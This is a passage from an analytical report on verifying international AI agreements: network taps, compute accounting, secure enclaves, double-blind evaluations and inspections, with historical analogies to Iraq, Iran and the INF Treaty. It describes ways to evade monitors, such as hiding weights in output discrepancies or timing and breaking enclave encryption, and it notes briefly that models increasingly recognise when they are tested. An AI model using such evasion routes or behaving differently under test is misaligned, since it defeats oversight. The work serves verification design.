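If 1 per cent of the records are false, the chance that 300 randomly chosen records are all genuine is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent, so 300 checks will find at least one false record with about 95 per cent probability. The total number of records hardly matters, so a giant data centre needs no more checks than a small one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that inspectors would need about 3,200 checks for a 96 per cent chance of exposing a host that falsifies one record in a thousand.

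The formula assumes that the sealed facility detects every false record it examines. If it detected only half, the inspectors would need about 600 checks for the same 95 per cent chance. A small share of false records can also conceal a lot of work. One per cent of a year's work on 100,000 chips equals three months' work on 4,000 chips.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that the checks need not be perfect. A state that wants to cheat while staying in the agreement has to escape detection every time, and it has no reason to try if the probability of detection multiplied by the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain. This argument is persuasive for small, repeated violations, but less persuasive when a state expects one hidden training run to give it a decisive lead, because it may not care much about exposure afterwards.

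Sampling tests only the records that the host supplies. To find out whether declared chips have also done unrecorded work, inspectors can compare the verified work with what the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. Suppose a site declares that it only answers customers' questions, and its 100,000 chips can each produce 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) a second, or 200 million in total. If the records account for only 150 million tokens a second, a quarter of the capacity is unexplained.

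The calculation depends on how fast the developer's software is. If the developer can secretly get 2,500 tokens a second from each chip, it can do the declared work in four-fifths of the time and use the rest for hidden training. Even a simple cap on computing is therefore harder to check when the host has better methods than the inspectors know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best speed a cluster could reach as an open research problem.

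Chips the host has not declared are a bigger difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus more on controlling declared chips than on finding hidden ones. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner but matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 chips, but they may miss smaller ones.

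If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other controls do. Devices on cables would not help, because inspectors can install them only at sites they have found. Inspectors would be in the same position as the IAEA, which does not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant is.

### A tap on every cable out of the building

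Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues do not try to solve that problem. Their design, first released in April 2026, deals with declared data centres. Devices called network taps, placed on every data cable between the data centre and the outside world, would hash everything that entered or left, so inspectors would not rely on the developer to hand over a commitment for every file. The inspectors would receive the hashes, and the host would keep the traffic.

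When the inspectors later challenged a hash, the host would send the original traffic to a verification facility. The facility would put the same questions to the same model, rebuild the resulting data stream, and hash it again. If the two hashes matched, the inspectors could be confident that the site had done the work it declared. After enough such checks, they could conclude that the chips had had little capacity left for other work.

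The taps are meant to keep the host from getting the results of forbidden work out of the building unnoticed, but they do not directly prevent the work itself. They should work well for a finished model, because a trillion bytes of weights are hard to hide among a site's normal traffic. They work less well for the outcome of an experiment, which a developer could report in a few yes-or-no signals. Cankaya and colleagues concede that trying to block every bit is probably futile, and they recommend additional checks inside the data centre, including taps on the cables between the chips.

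A developer could also try to hide results in ordinary-looking traffic. The design therefore sends all traffic through a gateway that overwrites technical fields where a sender could hide a message, and releases the data on a fixed schedule so that the timing carries no message either.

The gateway does not clean the model's answers. Rounding errors can make a model give slightly different answers to the same question on different computers, so the verification facility has to accept small discrepancies. A developer could use these to carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, a trillion-byte model could be sent out this way in less than three days. They regard this as by far the largest remaining gap.

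The obvious remedy is to make the computing exactly repeatable, so that the facility does not have to tolerate any discrepancy. Engineers have done this for the answers of some models. But a commenter on the online version of Cankaya's paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, objected that one unpredictable component in a developer's software would prevent an exact match, and that any update could introduce one. The demonstrations so far do not resolve this objection, because repeating one model's answers is much easier than repeating every training run on a whole site. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration that covers only finished models.

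### Why neither side has to trust the other's processor

The taps pose a greater risk to the host than to the inspectors. In the usual arrangement, the taps would read traffic after the site had decrypted it, so a tap rigged for spying could copy customers' questions, or code that researchers were sending to another site. Inspectors, for their part, worry that a tap built by the host would produce false hashes.

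The designers of information barriers for warheads faced the same two fears and mostly looked for a device that both sides could trust. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, each side needs to trust only its own electronics and can check the other's.

1. The inspectors' processor computes the hashes and sends them out as light through a glass fibre.
2. A splitter in the fibre gives the host a copy of the light. The host calculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirms that the inspectors' processor is sending nothing else.
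3. The signal passes through a device that belongs to the host, which reads it and sends it out again at times the host controls. This removes any message that the inspectors' processor had hidden in the timing or the properties of the light.
4. Another splitter lets the inspectors confirm that the host's device has passed on every hash unchanged.

Both sides have to trust the splitters, but these contain no electronics. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, which Cankaya says either side could check with a microscope. A processor is much harder to inspect. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any parts, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon.

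The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite the technical fields, and whoever chose those numbers could use them to send a message. Each side therefore commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. As long as one side chooses its number at random, the other cannot control the result.

Hashes of very short messages could still reveal their contents. If each hash covered one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, a rival could hash all 200,000 in advance and look up which token matched. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by hashing many packets together, for example 100 at a time, which leaves far too many possible combinations to try. Larger groups also mean fewer hashes to store, but the facility has to repeat more work for each challenge.

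### The price, and what exists

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively little for parts. For a full-scale site, the main expense they calculate is storage. They assume that 100,000 chips process queries at full speed all year, with each token sent in its own 200-byte message. The host would then need about 45,000 hard drives, costing roughly €22.5 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre, even though they deliberately assume wasteful use of storage. The estimate excludes the gateway, the guards and the verification facility.

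Nobody has yet reported building the device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python that handled about 39 million bits a second, whereas the site in their estimate would send out about 320 billion. The simulation's speed is weak evidence of how fast purpose-built hardware could run, since companies already sell fast network taps, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of them. *Fides*, an open-source project, imitates such a tap in software. But tests of the separate parts cannot show whether the whole system would withstand a state trying to defeat it.

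Progress on the rest of the system is uneven. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo Design, a hardware firm developing prototypes, rates the security of the computers that repeat the work, the installation of taps, and physical security as "not on track". Tests in which friendly experts attack the repeat computations have not started. Lucid has an interest in pointing out gaps because it wants support for its own test site. But the system's designer, Cankaya, is no more optimistic, and asked that *If you can't trust then verify* stress that the system is a proposal and that many pieces still need extensive work.

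### Six layers of checks

Network taps are one of six layers that Baker and colleagues describe. Each layer would provide largely independent evidence, so cheating that got past one might be caught by another. The table shows the obstacles they name and where a rival might place a listening device.

| Layer | How it checks | Main obstacle | Opening for a listening device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their own work | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers that one side distrusts | The chip itself, if its maker helps a rival |
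| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | The tap |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use, and secured computers repeat declared work | Probably needs separate computers that both sides trust | The meter |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal | None needed, since staff already know the secrets |
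| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie successfully | An interviewer's belongings |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings | Anywhere, since the layer consists of spying |

Baker and colleagues think that any one of these layers could verify compliance if fully developed. They expect that a state could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors at present, and that changing this will take substantial research. States would need little preparation to start using the layers that rely on people, but nobody knows how well those layers would work.

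The first layer would need the least equipment on site. But the page for *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that a chip's report on its own work is only as reliable as the company that made the chip, so Chinese inspectors would have to trust an American designer. This layer would also take the longest to put in place. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. For meters built into chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough chips have them.

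The newest experimental results come from sensors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running a small model or training one. He fitted a program to recordings of permitted work only, and it flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 bursts of training he hid among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

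At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could disregard alarms from isolated chips, since a large training run uses thousands at once, but Kimpson did not test that. He also found that the monitor can fail without warning if the operator runs training while inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like. The current also contains collateral information. Inspectors would receive about 200,000 readings a second from each chip, which might reveal a good deal about how a developer organises its work, so a box that passed on only the alarms would be safer for the host.

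### Access as a substitute for technology

Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the mechanisms they survey are years from being ready. They say that building computers secure enough for both sides to trust them to re-run the work is "a tall order". But they think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology.

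A host state that fears spies would find this less reassuring, because instead of a sealed facility it would have to accept resident inspectors, interviews, or temporary access to its code, all of which expose more information unrelated to the inspection. Objecting to inspections for fear of espionage is therefore more reasonable now than it would be if the technology worked.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is more hopeful. It concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some of them with existing hardware. The two assessments differ partly over what counts as ready. A method that uses only parts already on sale may still need years of testing against a determined opponent.

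Some simpler measures reveal very little. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Such a group could still answer questions, because text takes up little space, but it could not usefully join a large training run, in which groups of chips have to exchange huge updates to the model's weights. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the code. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so a limit that works today may later be too loose.

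*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow limits of this kind. It also includes a harsher alternative, under which the host must switch off any group of chips if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing, and the inspectors keep checking that the chips stay off. Chips that are off have no work to reveal, so this protects the host's methods very well, but it also deprives the host of computing it may have been using legitimately.

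### What could still leak

A rival would learn almost nothing from one verdict of "no violation", but inspectors would receive many. Cankaya also wants the sealed computers to accept new screening programs, so that inspectors can search old records for tricks they did not know about earlier. A program that checked whether a training run had used a particular method would let inspectors look for algorithmic secrets. The host could insist on approving each program first. But if it rejected one, inspectors would have to work out whether the host was protecting a secret or hiding a violation, much as they would if it had refused them entry.

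Failed checks can also leak information. In Cankaya's system each state brings its own computer to the sealed facility, and the facility releases a verdict only if the two computers agree. A dishonest inspecting state could program its computer to disagree whenever it found something interesting, which would send out one bit each time. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such disagreements, with an investigation if they exceed it.

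A mismatch between the repeated work and the record could mean that the host lied or that the equipment malfunctioned. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against treating ambiguous technical signs as proof of guilt. He wants states to agree beforehand on how they would investigate a mismatch, but does not specify a procedure. But a host that cannot produce a record matching its hash fails the check outright.

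Even before inspectors asked for a record, the number of hashes arriving each hour would show them roughly how busy the site was, because each hash covers a set amount of traffic. The host could hide this by adding dummy traffic. A hash alone doesn't show whether it covers a customer's question or a routine file transfer. Cankaya suggests that the host could supply labels so that inspectors can better choose what to challenge. But the labels would reveal part of what workload logs reveal, including when certain kinds of work took place.

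The sealed facility would be an attractive target, since a single piece of a training run includes a full copy of the weights. Cankaya proposes putting it inside the host's site, so that no confidential data would leave the site, even in encrypted form. The host could then search everyone who came out. But the inspecting state's computer would have read the records, and the host would be unwise to let it leave before making sure its memory was empty. The inspectors would have to guard that computer in their rival's building.

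Physical security also creates collateral information. Inspectors would continuously monitor who entered the data centre and which devices they touched, because someone could carry results out by hand. They would soon have a list of the site's engineers and their working hours. Iran would be very unlikely to accept this after the United States offered a reward for information about Iranian scientists.

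The host also could not hide a site's location from the people who installed the taps. This matters little for a very large data centre, which satellites would find anyway, but a smaller military site might depend on secrecy for its protection. Scher and Thiergart describe chips whose rough location can be verified by how quickly they answer servers around the world. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a thousandth of a second, so if a server receives a chip's reply within that time, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. This could show that declared chips had stayed in the country without revealing their address, but it would not show what they were doing.

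### Would this have stopped the antennas in Iraq?

According to Gellman's sources, antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays picked up Iraqi army traffic, which had nothing to do with the cameras. Hashing would not have helped, because it protects only the data a device is supposed to read. A tap that correctly hashed every packet could still contain a microphone, or an antenna that picked up signals from nearby equipment.

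Such a device would still have to get its recordings out. The splitters and the host's re-sending device would probably keep them off the official fibre, where the host sees every bit. A radio transmitter could bypass the fibre, but it would be easier to notice than in Iraq, where the camera relays already sent their pictures by radio and one more signal from a relay might not have seemed strange. A tap in a data centre has no reason to transmit by radio. The host could search for radio signals with its own receivers and block them by putting the taps in a shielded room.

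However, the system has a weak point. Inspectors would install sensors to detect whether the host was using radio signals or sounds from its servers to smuggle results past the taps. These sensors need antennas or microphones, so a host that opened one and found an antenna couldn't tell whether it was there for spying. Cankaya would let the sensors send the inspectors only an alarm, and would have both sides test them. Restricting what the sensors can send protects the host better than testing them, since a test may not reveal everything that a chip inside a sensor can do.

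According to Ekéus, Iraqi agents kept taking the relays apart. A host could likewise open taps that it chose at random, provided the inspectors had spares. Cankaya assumes that no such examination can show that a foreign chip is safe, but it could still reveal something as large as an antenna. The two sides' needs can also conflict. Kimpson assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe, a rule that an inspector needs to prevent tampering, but a host that remembered Iraq would want to take the probe to a laboratory.

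Cankaya also suggests that the host could require inspectors of diverse backgrounds who watch one another. UNSCOM was already international, but that did not prevent the reported operation, because Americans built and maintained the relays. A mixed team would have been an obstacle only if people from other countries had also worked on the relays and had known enough about radio equipment to recognise a part that did not belong.

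## Checking rules about algorithms themselves

Inspectors can enforce a cap on computing without examining a developer's methods, but the cap weakens as those methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the lowest rate, a developer three years from now could train today's largest permitted model with a twenty-seventh of the computing, or a much better one under the same cap. Some proposals would therefore also restrict research into better methods, and others would require tests of finished models. To enforce either kind of rule, inspectors would have to check what a developer most wants to keep secret.

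### Banning a method without describing it

A ban has to specify what it forbids, but everyone who reads a precise description of a method learns that the method is worth trying. A state could hardly propose a ban on a technique known only to its own developers, because the proposal would reveal it. If the description is vague, the two sides will disagree about what counts as a violation.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is deliberately vague. It would restrict training methods that "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", methods for spreading training over unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. A division of the treaty's technical body would define which research states must monitor and which they must prevent, and could change these definitions later. Every member state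 would have a representative in this division.

The details would therefore be settled by a committee that includes rival states, not by the treaty. A researcher who asked the committee whether an idea was allowed would reveal the idea. States would have to give the committee access to the research they monitor and report any forbidden method discovered by accident. The draft promises to protect secrets and tells inspectors to pass on only what is relevant, but another clause gives the United States and China unfiltered access to everything the technical body receives. A state with valuable methods would have good reason to refuse these terms even if it intended to obey the ban.

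American nuclear law covers a whole subject instead of listing individual secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all data about manufacturing atomic weapons secret by default, a rule known as "born secret". The rule applies even to academic work that the government neither owns nor commissioned, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains. It restricts what researchers can publish, but it doesn't help a rival find out whether they have stopped working on the subject.

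A treaty could instead list the methods it permits. The draft suggests such a list for medium-sized training runs, where inspectors would treat any unfamiliar method as a sign of forbidden research. Listing published methods would reveal no secrets, but developers also use unpublished ones, which they would have to disclose or stop using when the agreement began.

### Code, data and staff

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) is the most detailed treatment of how to check such a ban. Scher helped write the draft treaty and uses it as his framework, but he does not say which research it should ban. Leaving this open lets him survey 28 measures that could serve many different agreements. It also leaves out much of the difficulty, since some definitions of banned research would be far easier to enforce than others.

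Counting chips would not be enough to check rules about algorithms. Scher cites Peter Barnett's 2025 study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of those innovations with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster, where inspectors are more likely to be present.

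The table lists his main proposals for known developers, along with what each might reveal to a rival.

| Inspectors check | How | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Research code, experiment logs and documents | An AI system reads them and reports only possible violations | Which projects look new |
| Code for training runs on monitored chips | Software looks for methods that are neither already known nor irrelevant to the ban | That the developer has an unfamiliar method |
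| Training data | Software measures, for example, how much of the text another AI model wrote | The rough composition of the data |
| Finished models | Outsiders test for gains in ability that nobody can explain | How good an unreleased model is |
| Staff | Resident auditors, interviews, and monitoring software on work computers | Almost anything the staff know |

The check on large training runs would catch some work inspectors missed earlier. A secret laboratory might invent a forbidden method on a few chips, but it would risk exposure if it used the method on a monitored cluster. Scher also mentions a signed record of a developer's software that auditors could examine later. If the record included hashes of the code from when the agreement began, reviewers could tell that a method predated the agreement without anyone publishing it.

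Automated review is meant to keep human inspectors from reading the code. In Scher's example, the software might report that a piece of code "implements a novel training algorithm". Even this would reveal to a rival that the developer has found something new. A developer that has broken the ban can't complain much about that, but one flagged by mistake would lose a secret without having broken the ban. The first report could instead identify the file only by its hash and ask the developer to explain it.

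A simple rule about training data would be easier to automate. One of Scher's examples limits computer code to 5 per cent of the data, and a program could check that without showing the data to anyone. Proving that a model learned from those data and no others is harder, and he thinks the existing methods need more research. It is also hard to define a forbidden improvement in data.

Tests of finished models reveal less about methods. If an agreement holds computing and methods fixed, a sudden improvement in a model suggests somebody has broken a rule. But researchers cannot reliably predict how a change in training will affect a model's abilities, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Scher would therefore treat an unexplained gain as a reason to investigate rather than proof.

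The measures aimed at staff would alarm a host state most. An auditor who spends months among researchers will hear their ideas, and software that lets foreign inspectors oversee researchers' computers is hard to distinguish from espionage. Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. The statements would reveal nothing else, but he expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

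### Who supplies the reviewer

If software reads the code in place of inspectors, both sides have to trust it, just as they have to trust the detectors used on warheads. Software supplied by the host might overlook violations, and software supplied by the inspectors might report a false violation whenever it found something worth stealing.

Scher and Thiergart propose that two countries divide a related task, checking what people use a finished model for. One country writes a classifier, a program that sorts material into categories. The other runs it and confirms that it can send back only an answer such as "permitted" or "not permitted". A multinational committee could then examine the rejected material on computers with no outside connection.

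The host can measure how much a program that reviews code sends out, but it also needs to know what the program's answers mean. If the program is short, the host could read it line by line. But a program able to recognise a new training method would probably be a large AI model, and nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its weights. The two sides could test the model on examples of permitted and forbidden code, including some that each side had kept secret from the other. These tests would be better at exposing mistakes than deception.

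Another difficulty Scher points to is that inspectors must know the right review takes place every time. The technology for this is further along. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a model on a protected machine and lets outsiders verify which versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions are approved. Inspectors could use similar evidence to confirm that nobody had replaced the agreed reviewer, but not to judge whether the reviewer was any good.

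For company audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share. A summary would be more useful to an auditor than a one-word verdict, but also more useful to a rival, because a few pages can describe a training method. Baker and colleagues discuss how to confirm that models, data and code comply once both sides have a set of tests, but they leave open what the tests should look for. For rules about algorithms, the tests are the hardest part to agree on.

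### Two secrets in one machine

An inspector may have secrets too. Questions that test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could reveal what the inspecting state knows about such weapons, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe a way to test a model without the evaluator revealing its questions or the developer revealing its weights and code. Most of these researchers work for Google, which supplied the model for their trials, or for OpenMined, which makes the software.

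The test takes place in a secure enclave. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. Whoever set up the enclave can switch it off but is not supposed to be able to read its contents.

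Encryption protects both parties from the machine's operator, but not from each other, since a program inside the enclave could send one party's data to the other. The procedure therefore includes several checks:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the resulting hashes.
2. Each party verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. Anyone can build the software from its published source code and see whether the hashes match.
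3. If they do, the parties send their data and code to the enclave through encrypted connections.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages, but only if software confirms that those passages use nothing except functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. After both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result to one or both of them.

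Blacking out passages can work because even a secret model is built from ordinary operations such as addition and multiplication. The secret is how the developer has combined them. An evaluator who knows that the hidden code can only do arithmetic also knows that it can't send the questions anywhere.

In the main trial, AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had seen, on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the British AI safety institute, had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data.

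The general design sends the evaluator only overall scores, but in the main trial AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them. This posed little risk to Google, since the public can already query that model. A state would be unwise to let a rival read many answers from an unreleased model.

The trials showed that willing partners can complete the procedure. Trask and colleagues say that encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing, and that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles. They also admit to gaps. AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the list, because removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not reproduce every build of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the machine was running.

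Inspectors could use the same design to check a ban on methods. The developer would put in its training code instead of a model, and the inspectors would put in their reviewing software instead of questions. The inspectors would still need evidence that the developer had used this code, which they could get by repeating randomly chosen pieces of the training run.

### When the opponent is a state

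The enclave's guarantees hold only if the company running the machine and the company that made the chip do not conspire against the user. In the main trial, Google ran the machine and owned the model. AVERI could reasonably accept this because Google had little reason to cheat in a demonstration of its own system. If the enclave stood in the host's building, an inspecting state would be in a similar position, but it could not assume the same goodwill from the host.

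Someone with physical possession of the machine may be able to break its encryption. Researchers disclosed two such practical attacks in 2025, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that fixing the weakness behind both requires a change to the hardware. SC Media reports that Intel and AMD do not plan to issue fixes for one of the attacks. Cloud companies reduce the danger by guarding their buildings, which is why *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that users must trust the operator as well as the chip's maker. In an inspection, the guards would normally work for the host. The two states could instead guard the machine together, in a room that neither could enter alone.

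Joint guards would not protect either side from the maker of the chip. If the maker leaked the secret numbers or mishandled its certificates, nobody could trust the chip's signature. The lowest layers of software also belong to the maker, and outsiders cannot rebuild them. Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured because these layers are identical for every customer, so an operator can't alter them to target one victim. That may be enough for a business, but a government that knew of a flaw in every chip could exploit it only on the one machine that mattered.

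Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that Chinese regulators already worry that Nvidia's chips could pose security risks, although parts of China's defence industry still want them. American officials would have the same objection to a Chinese chip. If each side brought its own computer, as in Cankaya's system, the jointly guarded room would have to provide most of the protection for the secrets. An enclave would still make theft harder, but neither state could rely on it alone.

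Size is another obstacle. The main trial used a single Nvidia H100, but testing one of the largest models would require many chips with encrypted connections between them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) stresses that protection must cover everything from the questions entering the system to the answers leaving it.

### What twenty answers can reveal

Even a perfect enclave has to release an answer, and a yes-or-no answer can cut the number of possibilities in half. A training method that consists of 20 choices with two options each has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible versions. An inspector who could ask about each choice would know the exact version after 20 answers.

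Questions about compliance usually reveal much less, because the answer is seldom a surprise. A host should therefore care more about what inspectors ask than about how many answers they get. If both sides are 99 per cent sure that a check will find no violation, the result carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for a question with two equally likely answers. It would take nearly 250 such checks to reveal as much as the 20 questions about the method.

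Scores reveal more than verdicts. A test with 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible totals, so an exact score can carry almost ten bits, whereas "pass" or "fail" carries one at most. These figures suggest several limits on inspectors:

- **Tie every question to a rule.** Both sides should agree on the questions beforehand. Fixing them early is not enough by itself, because 20 questions written in advance can separate a million possibilities just as well as 20 that depend on earlier answers.
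- **Combine the results.** If an agreement has 20 rules, the enclave can report whether the developer has kept all of them instead of giving 20 separate answers. Inspectors would ask for details only after a failure.
- **Report a pass or a fail.** The exact score can stay in the enclave.
- **Limit repeat tests.** If inspectors may change the reviewing software slightly and run it again, a different answer shows them what the change picked up.

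Each limit also makes inspections less useful. Inspectors can't tell from a combined result what went wrong, and a fixed list of questions will become outdated as researchers find new methods. The two sides would have to renegotiate the list from time to time, and a proposal to add a question could reveal what a state had discovered.

Keeping the questions secret also means the host can't tell whether they concern forbidden abilities or its own methods. Inspectors could give the host a hash of each question before the test and disclose the question after they stop using it. The host could then prove that the inspectors had asked something improper, but it would be too late to protect the answer. Until then, the host's main protection would be how little information the enclave releases.

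### Interviews under agreed limits

If states don't trust the software, inspectors can ask researchers whether they have done forbidden work. The draft treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview a researcher while the researcher's home state watched. Its drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Twenty interviewers, each seeing five people a day, could meet all of them in 50 working days.

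The two sides could agree to limit questions to whether a researcher had worked on a forbidden project, where, and for whom. An observer from the host state could stop any question about how a method worked. But a nervous researcher might still reveal more than a program that outputs only yes or no. The observer's presence would also discourage honest answers, since few people would report a violation in front of the government that had ordered it.

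Suppose 50 of the 5,000 researchers work on a secret project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of admitting it if interviewed. If inspectors interview 300 people at random, they have about a 26 per cent chance of hearing an admission. If they interview everyone, the chance is above 99 per cent. These figures assume that the researchers decide independently and that all 50 are on the inspectors' list. A government would choose people it trusted for the project, so each one's chance of admitting it might be much lower than 10 per cent.

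Barnett warns that interviews would also lose value if researchers moved to countries that did not cooperate. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also refuse to open its classified research programmes. Even if it had no such programmes, its rivals would want access to confirm that. Inspectors will also learn less from interviews if AI systems take over much of the research, as Scher expects.

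### Switching the chips off

States that cannot agree on a safe way to review the work could switch off the chips, as the draft treaty requires when inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. Barnett describes this as a last resort. To confirm the shutdown, a rival's inspectors could count the chips, examine the unplugged cables and read the power meters. They would then learn how many chips the host had and how it had arranged them.

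The host would keep its methods secret, but leaving chips idle is expensive. The drafters put the price of 16 H100 chips in mid-2025 at about $500,000, so 100,000 of them would cost about $3.1 billion. If chips stay useful for four years, leaving them idle for one year wastes almost $800 million of hardware, plus any lost income. A state might accept this for one disputed building or for a few weeks, but it would be much less willing to switch off most of its chips, especially if its rival kept more of its own running.

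Switching off large sites would also do little to stop early research. The draft treaty does not monitor groups of 16 or fewer H100 chips, and around half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 study needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. Researchers could keep developing a forbidden method on a small cluster and try it at full scale once the large sites were running again.

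## Telling a protective refusal from a guilty one

Outsiders usually have to judge a refusal while it is happening, without the private papers that would show what the host state feared. The National Security Archive thinks the best available evidence of Iraqi thinking is probably what Saddam told the FBI in 20 interviews and five conversations in 2004, after the invasion. Outsiders can, however, examine at the time whether the inspection could prove compliance without also exposing the secret.

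| Case | What inspectors had to establish | What the host wanted to protect | Can the two be separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1996–1998 | That Saddam's guards were hiding no weapons material | How the guards protected him | Only partly, since the same men did both jobs |
| Iran since June 2025 | That nobody has diverted the enriched uranium | Where the uranium is, and what the bombs did | Hardly, while the uranium stays in Iran and attack remains likely |
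| INF Treaty | That no SS-20 left the factory | The design of the SS-25 | Yes, by measuring one stage of the missile |
| AI computing limits | How much computing went into training | Code, data and weights | Probably, for declared chips, but nobody has tested a full system |
| AI research limits | Whether developers use forbidden methods | The methods | Only for narrow questions agreed in advance |

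Coe and Vaynman call secrets "colocated" when they are in the same place as whatever inspectors have come to check. At Votkinsk, the Americans could learn what they needed by measuring the length of a missile stage, which revealed very little about how the SS-25 worked. Inspectors had no measurement that was both sufficient and similarly unrevealing for a barracks in Baghdad.

Inspecting for compliance with research limits resembles inspecting warheads, since in both cases the secret is the thing being inspected. But a warhead inspector only has to ask whether one object matches another, and an honest host's answer is always the same, so it doesn't reveal the design. An inspector enforcing a research ban has to ask whether a method is new, and the answer is useful to a rival even if the method is legal.

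### How open is open enough

Coe and Vaynman's model has an inspecting state and a host that could secretly arm. Under a deal, the host admits inspectors and does not arm. In return, the inspecting state gives it better terms on whatever they dispute. The deal lasts only if neither side would gain by breaking it.

The host weighs what it would gain from new weapons against the chance of exposure and what it would then lose. Its cheating becomes known if inspectors notice the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds and the host reveals its weapons to demand better terms. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a given period, and inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of noticing one that hasn't yet succeeded, the chance of exposure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 64 per cent. Deterring the host takes more openness when it could build the weapons quickly or when they would change the balance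 of power a great deal.

The inspecting state might prefer to exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building weapons of its own. In a form that follows Coe and Vaynman's proof, the condition that rules this out is:

W<sub>A</sub>(τ) + [λW<sub>N</sub> + (1 − λ)V − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

- **τ** is openness, measured as the chance that the inspecting state detects an attempt to arm in one period.
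- **W<sub>A</sub>(τ)** is what the inspecting state can expect from conflict (an attack or an arms race) if it starts one while the host is open to that degree.
- **W<sub>N</sub>** is what the host can expect from conflict once it has the new weapons.
- **V** is what the host can expect if the deal has ended and it does not yet have them.
- **λ** is the chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds.
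- **k** is the cost of that attempt.
- **δ**, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a benefit in the next period is worth compared with the same benefit now.
- **1/(1 − δ)** is the total value of what the two states are dividing, if it is worth 1 in every period.

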